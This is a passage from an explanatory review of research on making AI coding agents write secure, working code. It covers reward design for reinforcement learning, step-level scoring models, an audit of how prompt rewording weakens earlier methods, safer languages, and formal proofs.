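*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* reports a better trade-off between security and functionality for its own method, SecGent. With Sonnet 5.5, 93.3% of SecGent's programs worked and were secure, compared with 86.7% for Claude Code without a security instruction, and the share of working code fell by less than one point. The gain in programs that worked and were secure is about three of the 48 tasks, so it needs testing on more tasks.

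Using a different model as the reviewer might help more, because models miss different things. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the best of six models solved 25.1% of the tasks securely, while 44.0% were solved securely by at least one of the six. To reach 44.0%, a team would have to run all six models and always recognise a secure answer, so a real reviewer would achieve less. None of the models solved the other 56% securely.

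OpenAI sells a code-reviewing agent, Codex Security, which it introduced in March 2026. The agent works out how someone might attack a project, looks for vulnerabilities, tries to confirm them in an isolated environment and proposes fixes. OpenAI said the agent found nearly 800 critical vulnerabilities in 1.2 million commits over 30 days. Finding that many is useful, but the count doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities the agent missed or how often its fixes broke a program.

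Flood reports an outside test of a related product, OpenAI's Codex app with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 alone produced secure code for 483 of 730 requests, compared with 605 in the app and 640 in the app with an added security skill. The app made a bigger difference than the skill, but these results again come from a detector, with no check that the code worked.

### Training with SecureVibe

Developers can also train a model to write secure code without being asked. Wang and colleagues did this with SecureVibe, which builds on their finding that the less secure agent planned and tested for security less often. They first fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 35B on 1,648 examples of four tasks:

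- **Functionality-focused coding:** write a feature from a request that doesn't name the flaw.
- **Security-focused coding:** write a feature when the request names the type of flaw or describes the vulnerability.
- **Security planning:** identify the likely flaws before writing any code.
- **Security testing:** write a test that a secure version passes and a vulnerable one fails.

Only 205 of the examples were about planning or testing.

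One version of SecureVibe then uses reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 for secure, working code, 0.5 for working but insecure code, −0.5 for code that doesn't work, and −0.75 or −1 for submitting no usable change. As in the earlier login example, training favours attempts that score above their group's average. An attempt's advantage is its score minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

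Suppose that four attempts include two insecure programs that work, one secure program that works and one failure:

```text
                     insecure  insecure  secure  failed
reward                 0.5       0.5      1.0    −0.5    (mean 0.375, s.d. 0.545)
advantage              0.23      0.23     1.15   −1.61

advantage if only
function counted       0.58      0.58     0.58   −1.73
```

Training still encourages the insecure programs, but less than half as strongly as it would if rewards depended only on whether the code works, and it encourages the secure one much more. If the failed attempt had produced another working but insecure program, the average reward would rise to 0.625 and all three insecure programs would get a negative advantage. So the same rewards begin to discourage insecure code once the model fails less often.

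Security tests don't improve security when no attempt in the group is secure. With three insecure programs and one failure, the insecure programs get an advantage of 0.58, the same as they would without security tests. This is a practical problem because only about 15% of attempts at features in existing projects earned the full reward, compared with about 30% of attempts at web applications built from scratch.

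The other version of SecureVibe addresses this by adding hints. The model first writes an answer without hints. The training software then calculates how likely each token of that answer would have been if the model had also seen detailed hints, such as attack inputs and the expected safe behaviour. Training moves the model's probabilities without hints towards those with hints, so the model can learn something even from a group with no secure attempt.

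On BaxBench, the version without hints raised the share of working and secure code by 6.9 points and the share of working code, secure or not, from 32.9% to 41.1%. The hint-guided version did better on SusVibes. On 78 tasks involving types of flaw absent from the training data, its share of working and secure code rose from 7.7% to 19.2%.

The number of tasks with secure, working solutions rose from 6 to 15, while the number with working solutions rose from 16 to 30, so half of the working solutions were still insecure. If the secure share of working code had stayed the same, 30 working solutions would have included about 11 secure ones. More than half of the increase in secure solutions could therefore have come from getting more programs to work.

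The hint-guided version produced working code slightly less often than the model after fine-tuning on examples: 60.0% versus 62.0% on features in existing projects, and 46.8% versus 47.7% on new web applications. These differences could be random variation between runs, but Wang and colleagues attribute them to too much emphasis on security. Both results were still better than the original model's, and all versions of SecureVibe also improved on SWE-bench Verified, a general programming test.

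A model can also get feedback before it has finished a program. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodePRM*, trained a model to score each block of code as another model writes it. The score is the estimated probability that the block is safe minus the probability that it is vulnerable. When combining the scores, the method gives dangerous blocks more weight, so that many harmless blocks can't hide one bad one:

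```text
block scores                             0.9, 0.9, −0.8
ordinary average                         0.33
weighted average (each weight ∝ e^−score)  −0.35
```

The software generates several possible continuations and favours those that a scoring model rates higher. Yu and colleagues report that this makes the code more secure with no loss of function. But some of the scoring model's training labels came from static analysis tools, so it may have learned to miss the same flaws that those tools miss.

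### Small changes to the prompt

A method may work only for prompts that resemble those used to develop it. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues examined this problem in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (January 2026), an audit of three earlier methods. SVEN adds a learned prefix to the prompt, SafeCoder fine-tunes the model on secure examples, and PromSec repeatedly revises the prompt until a scanner finds nothing wrong.

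The researchers reworded the prompts in two main ways. They turned instructions into informal questions that a beginner might ask, and they reversed security comments, so that "validate inputs" became "disable input validation". With reversed comments, the share of SVEN's code that CodeQL classified as secure fell 13 points from 93.7%, and SafeCoder's share fell 8.4 points from 89.0%.

They then ran all three methods on tasks with tests for both function and security:

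| Method | Secure according to CodeQL, original prompt | Working and secure, original prompt | Working and secure, beginner's question | Working and secure, reversed comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 4.8% | 3.1% |

The reversed comment is a harsh test, because a model that disables validation is following the prompt. But any user might write a beginner's question, and it cut the share of working and secure code by more than half for all three methods. SafeCoder's share fell partly because it gave no answer to more than half of the prompts.

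However, the original prompts already gave poor results. PromSec's programs passed CodeQL's checks almost every time, but 60% of them didn't work. One task was to write a function that creates an encryption key. PromSec produced a script that created a suitable key but didn't define the function, so no other program could call it.

Tessa and colleagues also give slightly higher shares, 7.0% to 15.5%, for code that supposedly passed these tests and every other check. Adding checks can't increase the number of programs that pass, so the figures in the table are probably better. The joint results also leave out the same models without these methods, so they can't show how much security the methods added. All three methods used small or old models, such as CodeLlama 7B and GPT-3.5. Running the same rewording test on SecureVibe would show whether newer training methods are less fragile.

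### Safer languages and libraries

Some languages rule out whole types of flaw. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could use memory after releasing it, unless the programmer marks the code as unsafe. Flood found vulnerabilities in about 15% of the generated Rust programs, compared with 34% or 43% of the Python ones (Flood gives both figures).

Wu and colleagues found that agents produced working and secure code for 30% of the C tasks and only 14% of the Go tasks, although C is prone to memory errors and Go prevents most of them. The difference is largely due to the choice of tasks. Nearly all the C tasks tested memory safety, which the agents handled best, while many of the Go tasks involved injection, access control and files. A fair comparison would use the same tasks in every language.

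Choosing Rust would not prevent the flaw in `login_joined`, since a Rust programmer can also join strings into an SQL query. It could also reduce the share of generated code that works if the model is less proficient in Rust. Using a library with a safe default is often easier, as with the Python library for signed tokens.

### Proving that a program is secure

A formal proof can show that code has a certain property for every possible input, while a test checks only the inputs it tries. Somebody first has to state the property precisely, for example that each call to `log_failure` adds exactly one line to the log, whatever the name contains. A person or a model then writes a proof, and a program called a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows from the previous ones. This suits language models well, because the checker rejects a faulty proof however convincing it looks.

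The original `log_failure` lacks this property. Removing line breaks from the name makes a proof possible, but the proof depends on what counts as a line break. If the statement covers only the newline character, and the software that displays the log also starts a new line at a carriage return, the attack still works even though the proof is valid.

A proof covers only the properties in its statement. Someone could prove that `login_params` admits only people whose name and password match a row in the table, but it would still store every password as plain text. `verify_fast` and `verify_steady` always return the same answer, so a proof about their answers could not show that one of them leaks information through its timing. Proofs also depend on assumptions about other software, such as that the database treats a parameter as a value.

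Better models can do much of the proof writing, but someone still has to decide what to prove. The agents in the Last Secure Code Benchmark had the most trouble with this kind of decision, such as which data a reply may reveal. The experiments on prompts, feedback and training relied on tests, scanners and human or AI judges, so they don't show how often a current agent could prove a useful security property of a real application. To measure that, researchers could give agents security properties written by independent experts, then count how many of the resulting programs both work and have a proof the checker accepts.
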